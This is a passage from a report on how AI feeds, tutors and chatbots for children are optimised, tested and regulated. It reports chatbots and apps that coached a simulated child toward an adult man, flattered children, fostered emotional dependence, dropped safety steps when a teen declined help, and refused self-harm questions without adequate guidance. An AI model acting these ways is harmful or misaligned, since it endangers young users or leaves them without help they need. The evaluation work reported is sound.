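1. It keeps a range of estimates of the pupil's starting level, how fast she learns and how far she could get.
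2. After each problem, a language model counts her serious attempts and assesses her conversation with the chatbot. Asking what a line of code means suggests more progress than asking for the answer.
3. The software updates its estimates and simulates many possible sequences of easier and harder problems.
4. It picks the sequence with the best predicted performance, sets the first problem, and starts again.

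The researchers tested the system in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the pupils had the same chatbot, which held back answers until they had made an effort. Half got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and half got problems chosen by the software. In a final written exam without AI, the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 pupils who took part and excluded the rest for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating.

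The gain seems to have come from pupils engaging more with their practice. Engagement can therefore help a child when it means effort on a suitable problem and when developers judge the result by an exam she takes alone. The software's estimate of mastery is still a proxy. Both groups used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either group learned more than it would have without AI.

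## Can a system be optimised for a child's wellbeing instead?

Companies can rank content by more than predicted engagement, and several already do. They can give more weight to deliberate choices, predict survey answers, rate videos for quality or set fixed limits. When Meta added predicted survey answers to one of its feeds, users rated the videos they saw more highly and engagement rose too. But most published results cover users in general and measure satisfaction, interest or return visits. General wellbeing has hardly changed in company experiments, and the results don't show that any of these methods improves it for children.

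### The two videos again

In the earlier example, the science clip (video A) scored 0.60 and the body comparison (video B) scored 1.36, so the feed showed B to a 14-year-old boy. Suppose the company adds the predicted chance that he will later call each video worth his time. This is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, and its weight is w. Video A wins if:

0.60 + 0.70w > 1.36 + 0.30w

The weight must therefore exceed 0.76/0.40, or 1.9. If the developers also drop watch time, the starting scores fall to 0.20 and 0.46, and any weight above 0.65 is enough. They could instead admit only videos with a predicted chance above 0.5, which removes B whatever the weights are.

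All this assumes that the model predicts the boy's answer well. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers. If half of all answers are yes, well-calibrated predictions this weak mostly put the chance of a yes between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Change to the feed | Good predictions (A 0.70, B 0.30) | Weak predictions (A 0.55, B 0.45) | Wrong way round (A 0.45, B 0.55) |
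|---|---|---|---|
| Add the survey term | A wins if w is above 1.9 | A wins if w is above 7.6 | B always wins |
| Add it and drop watch time | A wins if w is above 0.65 | A wins if w is above 2.6 | B always wins |
| Admit only videos above 0.5 | Only A can appear | Only A can appear | Only B can appear |

A company that set w at 2 based on the first column would still show B if its predictions were weak. Dropping watch time makes the formula less dependent on a large weight, but predicted comments still supply 0.40 of B's remaining 0.46 points. The cut-off works even with weak predictions, as long as they fall on the right side of 0.5. If they fall on the wrong side, the cut-off does the most damage, because the boy can't find A even by scrolling down.

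### Giving deliberate choices more weight

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares user signals on four scales: whether the user acted on impulse or after thought, how much effort the action took, whether the user stated a preference or the company inferred it, and how clear the meaning is. A quick like does badly on most of these, and a changed setting does well. The report classes long watch time as deliberate but ambiguous. However, long watch time may not be deliberate when a child's feed plays the next video automatically.

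Pinterest, where users collect pictures and ideas, says in *A better internet is possible* that its algorithm prioritises "more conscious, active engagements", such as saving an idea. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest ranking system that also predicts whether users will return to what they saved. Most returns came within three days, but users took longer to return to ideas about events, health and home decoration than to those about finance or electronics.

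Deliberate signals are rare, so they need large weights, and large weights magnify prediction errors. Suppose the boy has a 5 per cent chance of saving A and a 1 per cent chance of saving B. With a weight of 20 for a save, A's total score is 1.60 and B's is 1.56. If the model wrongly puts the chance for B at 2 per cent, B's score rises to 1.76 and B ranks above A.

A deliberate choice can also be harmful. A girl with an eating disorder may save pictures of very thin bodies and return to them every day. A system that rewards saves and revisits would treat this as strong evidence that she wants more.

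Negative signals have produced some measurable gains. In a 2022 analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook used taps on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike. Ranking with this prediction raised "worth your time" survey results by 3.3 per cent and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent. The published figures don't separate teenagers from adults.

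### Predicting survey answers

Because a platform can't ask every user about every video, it surveys a small random sample, trains a model to predict the answers from behaviour, and applies it to everyone. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the aim as learning from plentiful behavioural data while matching the scarcer but better evidence from questionnaires. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues already used such surveys.

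The most detailed recent results come from Facebook's short-video feed. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that the company asked randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matched their interests. It trained a small model on the answers, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. The company then modestly boosted videos with a high predicted match.

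When the new model predicted a match, users agreed 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 48.3 per cent under Meta's earlier rules, so more than a third of its positive predictions were still wrong. Even so, in an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. The rise in engagement makes the change easier for a company to adopt, but it also means that people used the feed more. Meta gives no results for minors.

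The choice of question matters as much as the model's accuracy. A boy who worries about his body might truthfully say that video B matches his interests "a great deal" but also that it wasn't worth his time.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three survey questions on a large platform in 18 countries. The questions asked whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. For learning and do-it-yourself videos, answers about returning correlated more strongly with answers about time (0.69 on average) than with answers about interests (0.55). For celebrity and fashion videos, they correlated less strongly with answers about time (0.51) than with answers about interests (0.65). A wish to see more is therefore weaker evidence that the last video was worthwhile for celebrity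 videos than for learning videos.

The researchers, at Meta, favoured the question about returning because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. Ranking with it improved retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day test. A visit the next day is a very short-term measure of value, although the paper's subtitle refers to "Long-Term User Value". The researchers checked that people understood the question by interviewing eight users, all adults.

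Wording causes further problems. Participants at the workshop said that people nearly always choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube once made "absolutely outstanding" the top answer to spread out the responses.

For younger children, the timing of a question may matter more than its wording. They can answer more easily straight after a video, but a child who has just laughed at a prank may answer on impulse. If the company asks the next morning, she has had time to reflect, but she may not remember the video.

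### Rating quality

A quality rating describes the video, so it is the same for every viewer. People rate a sample of videos, or a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the ranking formula adds or subtracts points based on the rating. The method doesn't depend on what a child finds hard to stop watching. YouTube already uses quality principles for teenagers, but it hasn't published how much they count in ranking or how they affect wellbeing.

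A company can also change the formula for a whole subject. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had special rules for ranking political and health content. A company could do the same for videos about bodies when the viewer is a minor. In the two-video example, removing only comments from the formula leaves B ahead by 0.96 to 0.50. Removing both comments and watch time puts A ahead by 0.10 to 0.06, without using a survey.

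Another approach is to focus on the users who see the most of a particular kind of content. A 2021 paper by Singh and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a change to YouTube's recommendations that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5 per cent of users most exposed to it. This approach fits the problem that the avatar audits found, where a feed fills with sad videos for a child who keeps watching them.

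A wrong quality rating affects every user. If a classifier mistakes frank sex education for sexual content, every teenager loses access to it, including those with nobody else to ask. Companies also have to pay raters who understand each language and the slang that teenagers use in it.

### Limiting hours

A company can limit hours without predicting what is good for a child. It needs only the child's age and the time, so the limit fails mainly when the age is wrong. But the limit cuts off maths lessons as well as prank videos, and sometimes conversations with friends.

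Most platforms rely on reminders instead. Pinterest has prompted teenagers to put their devices down during school hours since April 2025, and 4.5 million teenagers in six countries have seen the prompts, according to Social Media Today. That figure doesn't measure how many of them put their devices down.

*Learning to Take a Break*, by Saig and Rosenfeld, proposes software that learns when to suggest a break to each user, based on equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. The software is optimised for long-term engagement, so it would favour breaks that keep people using the service. Those breaks may also be good for a child, but the software wouldn't measure whether they are.

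Settings that are on by default have much more effect than settings people have to turn on. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case and by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 per cent left it on when it was already on. A break reminder that a teenager has to find and turn on will probably reach few of those who need it.

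### Learning from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer what users value from when they come back. They build on the idea of an impulsive and a reflective self, and assume that a tempting session brings a user back soon or not at all, while a worthwhile one keeps bringing her back for longer. In their model, the rate at which she opens the app is:

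visit rate = μ + sum over past visits of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is her usual rate and s is the time since each past visit. A session triggers α₁ extra visits through temptation and α₂ through lasting value, and both numbers depend on what she saw. The two β terms set how fast each effect fades, and β₁ is larger because temptation fades faster.

The researchers' main test set β to 4 for visits due to temptation and 1 for visits due to value. If time is in days, 98 per cent of the visits due to temptation come within a day, compared with 63 per cent of those due to value. Later visits therefore show which sessions were worthwhile. The software estimates both effects from the pattern of visits and ranks content only by value.

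Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two effects can be told apart under certain conditions. In their simulations, ranking by estimated value achieved the highest possible value. Ranking by engagement achieved about half as much, even when tempting and worthwhile content conflicted only slightly.

However, they tested the method only on artificial data that followed their own model. When the two effects faded equally fast, the method could not separate them. One test also used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user. A girl who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that much data, and her tastes would change much sooner.

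The method is least reliable for the children of most concern. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, in which people may keep returning regardless of their experience. If a teenager opens an app every day out of compulsion, or because her friends are there, the software could wrongly count her visits as a sign of lasting value. The researchers also warn against simply maximising daily users, the goal given in TikTok's leaked document, because a company could raise that number with tempting content.

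### Judging changes over a year

Whatever a company puts in its formula, launch tests are usually too short for deciding which changes to keep. In a long-term holdout, the company leaves a random group of users on the old version for months and compares them with everyone else. This can reveal slow effects, such as the eventual gains from quality ratings at YouTube and Facebook.

General wellbeing has also proved hard to change in holdout experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with users kept off it for six months, and found no difference in wellbeing. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. But the new ranking was still based on interactions, so the result doesn't show that a target closer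 to wellbeing would fail.

More specific outcomes are easier to improve. When Instagram hid like counts in a test, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 per cent, while general wellbeing stayed the same. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", explaining that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but difficult to improve their general wellbeing. This is the platforms' clearest statement about minors, though it includes no figures.

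In a year-long test, some children would stay on an inferior version, and researchers couldn't tell which of the year's changes had helped. They also know little about how long to wait. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published work on how users' experience of recommender systems develops over time, or on how long a change takes to have an effect.

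### What Better Feeds recommends

*Better Feeds* combines several of these methods into a policy. Its 16 contributors include academics and former platform employees, although not all of them agree with every point. Four also helped to write the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two works are not independent. The main recommendations are:

- Platforms should publish their input data, the approximate weights in their formulas, and the measures by which they judge long-term value and their own product teams.
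- Users should have a choice of ranking systems, including one designed for long-term value, and platforms should obey the preferences users set.
- Minors should get the long-term version by default. If a platform doesn't know enough about what has long-term value for minors, it should give them a feed without personalisation.
- Platforms should run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the results and let independent auditors check them.

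Publishing the measures used to judge product teams could be especially revealing, because a formula doesn't show what the company rewards its engineers for. Auditors would also check that the company keeps the old version in working order, because neglecting it would make the new one look better. Changes that prevent direct and immediate harm could go to everyone, including children in the holdout group, who otherwise keep the old version.

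The default for minors is the weakest part of Moehring and colleagues' proposal. They define long-term value by users' own "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", which is a reasonable standard for an adult, but a ten-year-old may have no considered view about sleep. They suggest that platforms could also follow advice from public health authorities, but then adults are deciding what the child should value.

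They intend the fallback partly as an incentive, since companies dislike giving up personalisation. Yet they report that chronological feeds, a common alternative to personalised ones, reward spam and can expose users to more abuse. If a company didn't respond to the incentive, children would be left with the worse feed.

### Can people game the new measures?

Any measure that affects ranking gives somebody a reason to manipulate it. Creators can ask their followers to save a video as easily as they ask for likes. Some users report posts to suppress opinions they dislike, and some platforms have responded by limiting how much such reports count. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because the company chooses whom to ask, but creators can still learn which videos get favourable answers.

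The company itself has the most freedom to choose a measure that suits it. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its measures of misinformation. A company could also choose a question whose scores rise with time spent on the platform.

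One protection is to keep some measures out of the ranking formula. If a company ranks by predicted survey answers but judges the result by children's sleep, better predictions will count as success only if the children also sleep better. Surveys by outsiders help too. Moehring and colleagues point out that regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people regularly about their experiences online, without needing data from the platforms.

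### How much more data about children would this take?

The methods require very different amounts of data about a child. A quality rating needs no data about the viewer, and a time limit needs only her age and how long she has used the app. Predicting survey answers requires some children to answer questions and the company to analyse every child's behaviour. The return-visit model, which is also the least tested, is the most intrusive because it needs a long record of each child's sessions.

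Measuring wellbeing directly would mean asking about sleep, mood and friendships, which are more sensitive topics than viewing history. But a company needs a wellbeing score only for each group it compares, not for every child, and several thousand young people in each group could be enough to detect a small effect. Researchers could recruit them with their families' consent and store their answers separately from the data used for ranking.

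### Who decides what is good for a child?

The objection that a wellbeing target is paternalistic has some merit. Somebody would have to decide whether a 13-year-old should see more science and less celebrity gossip, or whether a video about sexuality is supportive or unsuitable. Parents, teenagers and companies will often disagree, and a company that hides its judgement inside a "quality" score makes that judgement hard to challenge.

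A company that ranks by watch time has also decided what should count, so an engagement target doesn't avoid the decision. The better reply is to choose goals that few people dispute. Almost anyone would consider fewer approaches from adult strangers and fewer nights of lost sleep improvements, and a company can pursue them without a theory of what makes a good childhood. These goals don't help it choose between two harmless videos, where there is a stronger case for leaving the choice to the child.

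Children could also help to set the goals. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) observes that designers usually decide what a recommender system should achieve, and that users take part mainly as test subjects. A teenager in an A/B test can react to two versions of a feed but can't object that both are optimised for the wrong goal. The paper argues that users and others affected should be "full co-designers" who help to choose the goals and the tests. A group of 14-year-olds might, for example, write the survey question themselves, or decide that a good feed lets them stop when they meant to.

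Co-design began in Scandinavian workplaces, where early projects worked to strengthen trade unions so that employees could influence the technology they used. Children have no union, and a company that invites 20 of them to a workshop can ignore what they say. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that their field has few examples of how to build a wide range of people's values into a working system. The children who attend may also differ from those most at risk, since a teenager who scrolls until 3 a.m. may be less likely to volunteer. Even if the participants agree on a goal, the company still has to test whether the feed they designed helps other children.

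## How do design codes and tests check a system's effect on children?

Design codes give developers questions to answer while they build a system, and tests measure how the finished system behaves. 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* includes the question of what a system is optimising for, but the code is voluntary. Tests in 2026 found that chatbots still often fail young users, but do much better when developers give them the user's age. Most tests score single answers or short conversations, so they can miss harm that builds up over weeks.

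### The nine stages of the 5Rights code

The code dates from March 2025 and covers the whole life of an AI system. At most stages, the team checks its work against nine criteria, including safety, fairness, reliability and suitability for children's stage of development. It then fixes any problems, tests the changes and keeps a written record for the company's executives to approve.

One of the code's case studies describes a general chatbot that its makers expect children to use for schoolwork. Its answers are typically 85 to 99 per cent accurate, and the company has no plans to warn pupils about mistakes or about school rules on cheating. 5Rights Foundation recommends better accuracy, visible warnings and a full review of content that is legal but harmful. But this case study covers only the transparency stage. A chatbot with all these warnings could still raise practice scores and lower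 exam scores, as the one in the Turkish experiment did.

The table applies all nine stages to a homework chatbot. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Stage | What the code requires | Example for a homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A team that includes experts in child development, and one accountable leader | Bring in a maths teacher |
| Intentions | A precise statement of what the system is for | Decide whether "help with homework" means finishing it or learning from it |
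| Data | An audit of the data sources | Ask the model's supplier whether it had consent to use children's work |
| Development | Clear instructions on how to combine the inputs and what to optimise for | Decide how much a pupil's thumbs-up counts |
| Deployment | A launch report that lists remaining risks and disagreements in the team | Report that many pupils copy the answers |
| Monitoring | Separate records for children | Check how pupils do in later tests without the chatbot |
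| Transparency | Explanations that children can understand | Tell pupils how often answers are wrong |
| Complaints | A way for children, parents and teachers to report problems | Let a teacher complain without opening an account |
| Retirement | A plan for withdrawing the system | Let pupils save their work first |

At the data stage, the team must check that its data are complete, balanced, accurate, traceable and lawful. It must also find out how reliable any recorded ages are, for instance whether users only ticked a box. A company that builds on another firm's model remains responsible for that firm's data, so it must either audit the data or have good reason to trust the firm's assurances.

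### Asking what a system is optimising for

At the development stage, the team must know how data sets are "prioritised, combined, or weighted" and ask "What is the AI model optimising for?" It must also consider whether that aim is appropriate when the outcome is likely to affect a child. The makers of a homework chatbot might optimise for correct solutions, thumbs-up ratings, or pupils solving the next problem alone, and only the last of these gives them a reason to have the chatbot withhold an answer.

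The code doesn't list acceptable targets, so a good result depends on the judgement of the team and its executives. The code requires executive approval at every stage except development. Executives approve the system's purpose before development and a full report before launch, but the detailed list of contents for that report doesn't mention the optimisation target. A company could therefore follow the code quite closely without its chief executive ever discussing the target.

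In another of the code's case studies, a social media company wants users to accept more friend suggestions, partly so that they will spend more time on its platform. Its system favours accounts whose posts resemble what a user watches in sessions of 60 minutes or longer, and it counts negative reactions as engagement. The suggested fixes concern contact with strangers, age checks and European law, but none removes the preference for hour-long sessions. 5Rights Foundation says that its examples are not exhaustive.

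The code forbids a company from building a system if the training data create risks to children that the company can't sufficiently reduce. If the system can't meet the code for some other reason, the company must keep it away from children or abandon it. A lack of money doesn't exempt a company, and a small start-up with an image generator needs protections as thorough as a large company's.

In one case study, a video platform has built a system to target advertisements for weight-loss products and cosmetic surgery at women and girls aged 13 to 30, especially those who watch videos on depressing themes. 5Rights Foundation concludes that the project "as scoped is not viable". Better predictions would make the system worse for girls, because it would find the vulnerable ones more reliably.

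### How other guidance compares

The Digital Futures Commission's *Child Rights by Design* (2023) offers designers 11 principles, each with a question about their product. The questions on privacy and safety mainly concern data, content and contact. The question on agency is whether designers have taken steps to reduce "compulsive and exploitative product features", which would include autoplay on a feed. The questions on best interests and wellbeing are broad enough to cover what a system is trained to maximise, but none of the 11 asks about it directly. A team could remove autoplay and still rank videos by watch time.

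IEEE 2089-2021 is the engineering association IEEE's standard for age-appropriate digital services. Beeban Kidron, the founder of 5Rights Foundation, describes it in her foreword to the 11 principles as "a comprehensive risk assessment process". Such a process can catch a harmful optimisation target, but only if the team considers the target as a possible risk.

UNICEF's policy guidance on AI for children is broader still, because it addresses governments as well as companies. The agency piloted an early edition, and Pothong and Livingstone (2025) report in *Global developers' insights into Child Rights by Design* that AI's opacity made the guidance hard to apply. Opacity is a particular problem for checking a system's objectives. A school that buys a tutoring program can read its privacy policy and look at its content, but may have no way to find out what the developer trained it to do.

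Of these four, the 5Rights code deals most directly with what a system is built to optimise. None of the four is binding on its own, unlike Britain's statutory children's code.

### What developers told researchers

Pothong and Livingstone interviewed 36 developers and seven academics or child rights experts in 15 countries. Most of the developers didn't know about children's rights or the resources that could guide them. Developers who already made products for children considered a wider range of needs, while the others focused on privacy and safety, which the law more often covers.

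Several described pressure from clients or a lack of money. The founder of a British design agency said that clients often wanted repetitive "bums-on-seats content" and that the agency couldn't afford to turn the work down. A product manager in Indonesia had ideas for features but no time to build any that the client's leadership hadn't prioritised. The head of a German social media start-up did many safety tasks by hand because the company couldn't afford the software.

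The co-founder of a design company in Israel and the United States said that only a minority of designers read guidelines because they want to make a difference, and that most "just do what they need to do". This suggests that laws will influence more companies than voluntary codes. But a Brazilian game developer complained that heavy regulation had made children's products unprofitable, so that children ended up with products meant for somebody else.

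Pothong and Livingstone found some signs that organisations use outside guidance. A developer in Kenya followed UNICEF's directions because its clients included UN bodies, and a Sri Lankan charity used material from Australia's online safety regulator. The researchers recruited through their professional networks and LinkedIn, so their interviewees may have been more interested in children's rights than most developers. They recruited the last participants in 2024, before the 5Rights AI code existed, so the interviews can't show whether anyone uses it.

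Another Brazilian developer had a neuropsychologist evaluate an educational game's effect on the cognitive functions of 300 children. This is much stronger evidence than a completed checklist. But the developer also worried that pupils with the game at home might "play, play and play" because it had no end, a problem that a test of cognitive functions wouldn't detect.

### Early tests of chatbots rewarded refusal

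Researchers usually test language models with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items and a method for scoring the answers. Three benchmarks for children appeared in 2025:

- Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025), in *MinorBench*, drew on the case of a middle-school chatbot that some pupils had misused. The researchers, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, wrote the questions by hand and checked whether six models refused unsuitable requests. The results varied substantially.
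- Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-Child-LLM*, tested models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. They used questions designed to provoke bad answers and found serious weaknesses.
- Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SproutBench*, tested 47 models for ages 0 to 18. Scores for interactivity tended to be lower where scores for age-appropriateness were higher, with a correlation of −0.48.

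The last result should concern companies that want lively conversation, although a correlation between scores doesn't show that making a chatbot more interactive makes it less suitable for children.

Refusal is easy to score but is often a poor answer. If a girl asks how to hide self-harm marks before a gym lesson, a chatbot that declines avoids giving harmful advice but does nothing to help her. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners about chatbots' replies to young people. It criticises existing tests for assuming, without checking, that answers such as refusals are appropriate.

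Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, used a broader standard for children aged 7 to 11. They wrote 500 questions based on online discussions among parents, teachers and childcare workers. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety, emotional support and whether a child could understand it. When nothing indicated that the user was a child, 84 per cent of answers about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance.

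Arif and colleagues also examined 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. Sixteen advised the child to turn to a parent or relative without checking that this person was safe. Only 20 clearly recommended an adult who wasn't involved. "Talk to a trusted adult" is usually good advice for a nine-year-old, so a simple scoring rule that rewards it would miss cases where the advice could send a child to the person harming them.

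### Telling the model that the user is a child

Arif and colleagues asked 13 models the same questions in three ways. The first gave no sign of the user's age, the second hinted that the user was a child by mentioning things like a school friend's drawing, and the third said that the user was 7 to 11. Compared with the first, average scores out of 5 rose by 0.89 points with the hints and 1.67 points with the stated age. All 13 models scored above 3.8 when told the age, and the best scored 4.98.

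Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning*, reports a similar pattern from KORA, a project that tests AI for child safety. On average, the 32 models failed in nearly half of the situations, but every one improved when told the child's age. Scores rose by an average of 26 points out of 100, but by only 14 for psychological and emotional safety.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results for current models. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 situations involving teenagers aged 13 to 17. An AI model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots, and another AI model scored the replies against 22 criteria. In half of the conversations, the chatbot had an extra instruction with the user's age and directions to put safety first and avoid emotional dependence.

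| Criterion | Failed without the instruction | Failed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Avoiding romantic or sexual roleplay | 26% | 5% |
| Not helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

Without the instruction, the best chatbot, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed 14.0 per cent of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash, failed 62.4 per cent of the time. The overall figures overstate how often chatbots failed in a single conversation, because Mock and colleagues ran several versions of each situation and counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any of them. In one comparison of individual conversations without the instruction, the failure rate was 20 to 24 per cent.

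The improvement on emotional dependence is also smaller than it looks, because most of the replies that no longer failed met the criterion only partly. The share that met it fully rose from about 4 to about 18 per cent.

The researchers achieved these gains with a written instruction, without retraining the models or changing what they had been trained to maximise. This is encouraging for developers who want a quick improvement. But a company has to know which users are children before it can give the instruction, and a good score with the instruction is weak evidence about the model's objective.

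### How far to trust an AI judge

Human experts can't read tens of thousands of conversations, so these tests rely on AI judges. Mock and colleagues checked their judge by having ten clinicians review 30 conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of clinicians on 91 per cent of decisions, but most of these were only about whether a criterion applied. For the 58 decisions about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That is good enough to detect large differences between chatbots, but less reliable for small ones.

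The choice of judge could also favour some models. Arif and colleagues chose a judge from DeepSeek, and another DeepSeek model got the highest score when the questions gave no sign of the user's age. The judge was stricter on average than the others they considered, so the result may be fair, but a judge from another company would have removed this doubt.

### Ratings of the products children use

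Most benchmarks test a model alone, but children use apps that add instructions, filters and settings. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 apps in their default state, with an AI model playing the child. An AI judge graded 47 per cent of the 1,144 conversations as failing. Seven apps coached a simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Apps that flattered the child tended to be the least safe.

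The apps' settings and policies generally looked safer than their conversations, so checking only parental controls would have given too favourable an impression. However, KORA ran only four conversations per app on each of its 26 risks, so one bad conversation changes an app's failure rate for that risk by 25 percentage points.

Common Sense Media, which gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating, rated the versions of Google's Gemini chatbot for under-13s and teenagers "High Risk" in *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025). Its testers thought both were adult products with some extra safety features.

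Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* (2026) describes more than 2,600 searches on accounts for users aged 11 and 15. Google's AI answers missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts, and some recommended a helpline that had closed in 2023. AI Mode, the conversational part of the search engine, completed all 180 homework assignments the testers gave it, and schools had no setting to turn it off. The testing institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

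Of these results, the homework one comes closest to testing what a product is built to optimise, because it suggests that the product fulfils the request rather than helping the pupil learn. The 32 models tested in KORA also scored lowest in this area, with 16 out of 100 for academic dishonesty and 14 for "cognitive atrophy", the risk that a child stops thinking for herself. Neither test measured learning, though, and a pupil who studies a full solution after trying the problem may learn from it.

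Some companies act on such results. According to KORA, the makers of an app called Pebble switched model providers and rewrote their instructions after a poor result, and a company called Skolon is adding KORA scores to the menu where users choose a model. These examples come from KORA itself, but they suggest that a score can be more influential than a principle because buyers can use it to compare products.

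### What short conversations miss

Suppose a chatbot sends a lonely 13-year-old girl 20 replies a night, and 2 per cent of them suggest that it understands her better than her friends do. A tester who reads one reply will probably see nothing wrong. Even a reply of that kind might pass a test, because "I'm always here if you want to talk" is a kind thing to say once. After 30 nights, the girl has read about 12 such replies and may have stopped calling her friends.

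An overall safety score may not show this either. In KORA's test of 32 models, whether a model avoided acting like a human companion explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in overall scores. A company could therefore raise its score considerably without making its chatbot act less like a human companion.

Some of these problems show up in longer conversations. In simulations by Arif and colleagues, answer quality fell by up to 0.96 points as a child asked follow-up questions. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scores single answers and longer conversations separately, and even the leading models scored below zero in some cases.

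Mock and colleagues copied each conversation at a key moment and had the simulated teenager respond in different ways. Without the extra instruction, chatbots failed on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager turned down help from other people than when the teenager accepted it. With the instruction, the difference was 1.6 points. The reasoning saved from some models included cases where the model noticed a risk but left out a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. One model wrote, "Doesn't want to push counseling immediately since user already declined it." A model that follows the user's wishes can therefore fail the teenagers who most need somebody to keep encouraging them to accept help.

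### Simulating a month

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, tried to test a whole month. They simulated 432 relationships between a young user and a chatbot, each lasting 30 days with up to seven exchanges a day:

1. Software writes a scene for the day, such as an ordinary school event or a situation that might tempt the chatbot into a bad reply.
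2. An AI model plays the user, guided by memories of earlier days and by numbers for traits such as separation anxiety.
3. After the conversation, another model adjusts those numbers by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. An automated judge scores the chatbot's behaviour from 0 to 4.

The chatbots scored worst on encouraging too much trust in their own authority, and second worst on emotional dependence. Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests overestimate safety. Their main evidence is that by day 30, only 38 to 56 per cent of relationships, depending on the model, had an average score at least as high as on the first day.

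This evidence is weaker than it looks because a relationship's average score can fall below its first day's score even when the chatbot isn't getting worse. If daily scores vary around a steady 3, about half of the relationships will start on a better day than average, and their averages will then fall. The study's estimates stabilised after about 20 days, or 140 exchanges, but averages also stabilise with more data when nothing is changing. Comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would be a better test for decline.

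The simulation also can't show how a real child would change. The simulated girl becomes more dependent because one AI model predicts that she would and another simulates her that way. Emotional dependence was one of the weaknesses that appeared early, so shorter tests can detect some of the risk.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed real users of Character.AI twice. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, through less interaction with other people. Simulations try to anticipate slow effects like this one. The link may also arise because people who were already withdrawing from their friends turned to a chatbot. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* announces a planned test that will track how conversations develop.

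AI companies already hold records of how young people's use changes over months. Herlin asks them to share anonymised data with independent researchers, who otherwise can't see what children ask, when they show distress or how their reliance on a chatbot grows.

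## What do European, British and Australian rules say about objectives?

Most European, British and Australian rules leave a company free to choose what its feed maximises. They limit the data the feed can use, the features around it, the content it can recommend, or the age at which a child can open an account. The European Union's proposed KIDS Act would go further by turning off ranking based on minors' behaviour by default and requiring companies to measure effects on mental health. In preliminary findings, the European Commission has also accused TikTok of addictive design and of leading users into harmful "rabbit holes".

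| Rule | What it mainly reaches | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Signals and features, through guidelines on minors; risks on very large platforms | In force |
| EU KIDS Act | Signals, features, measures of success, access by age | Proposed in September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Features, advertising, spending in apps | Proposed in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Harmful exploitation of age; records of what some school systems optimise | Ban in force, school duties to follow |
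| UK Age Appropriate Design Code | Use of children's data, including profiling | In force |
| Ofcom's codes for children | Content that feeds recommend | In force |
| Australia's minimum age law | Access by age | In force |

### The Digital Services Act and its guidelines

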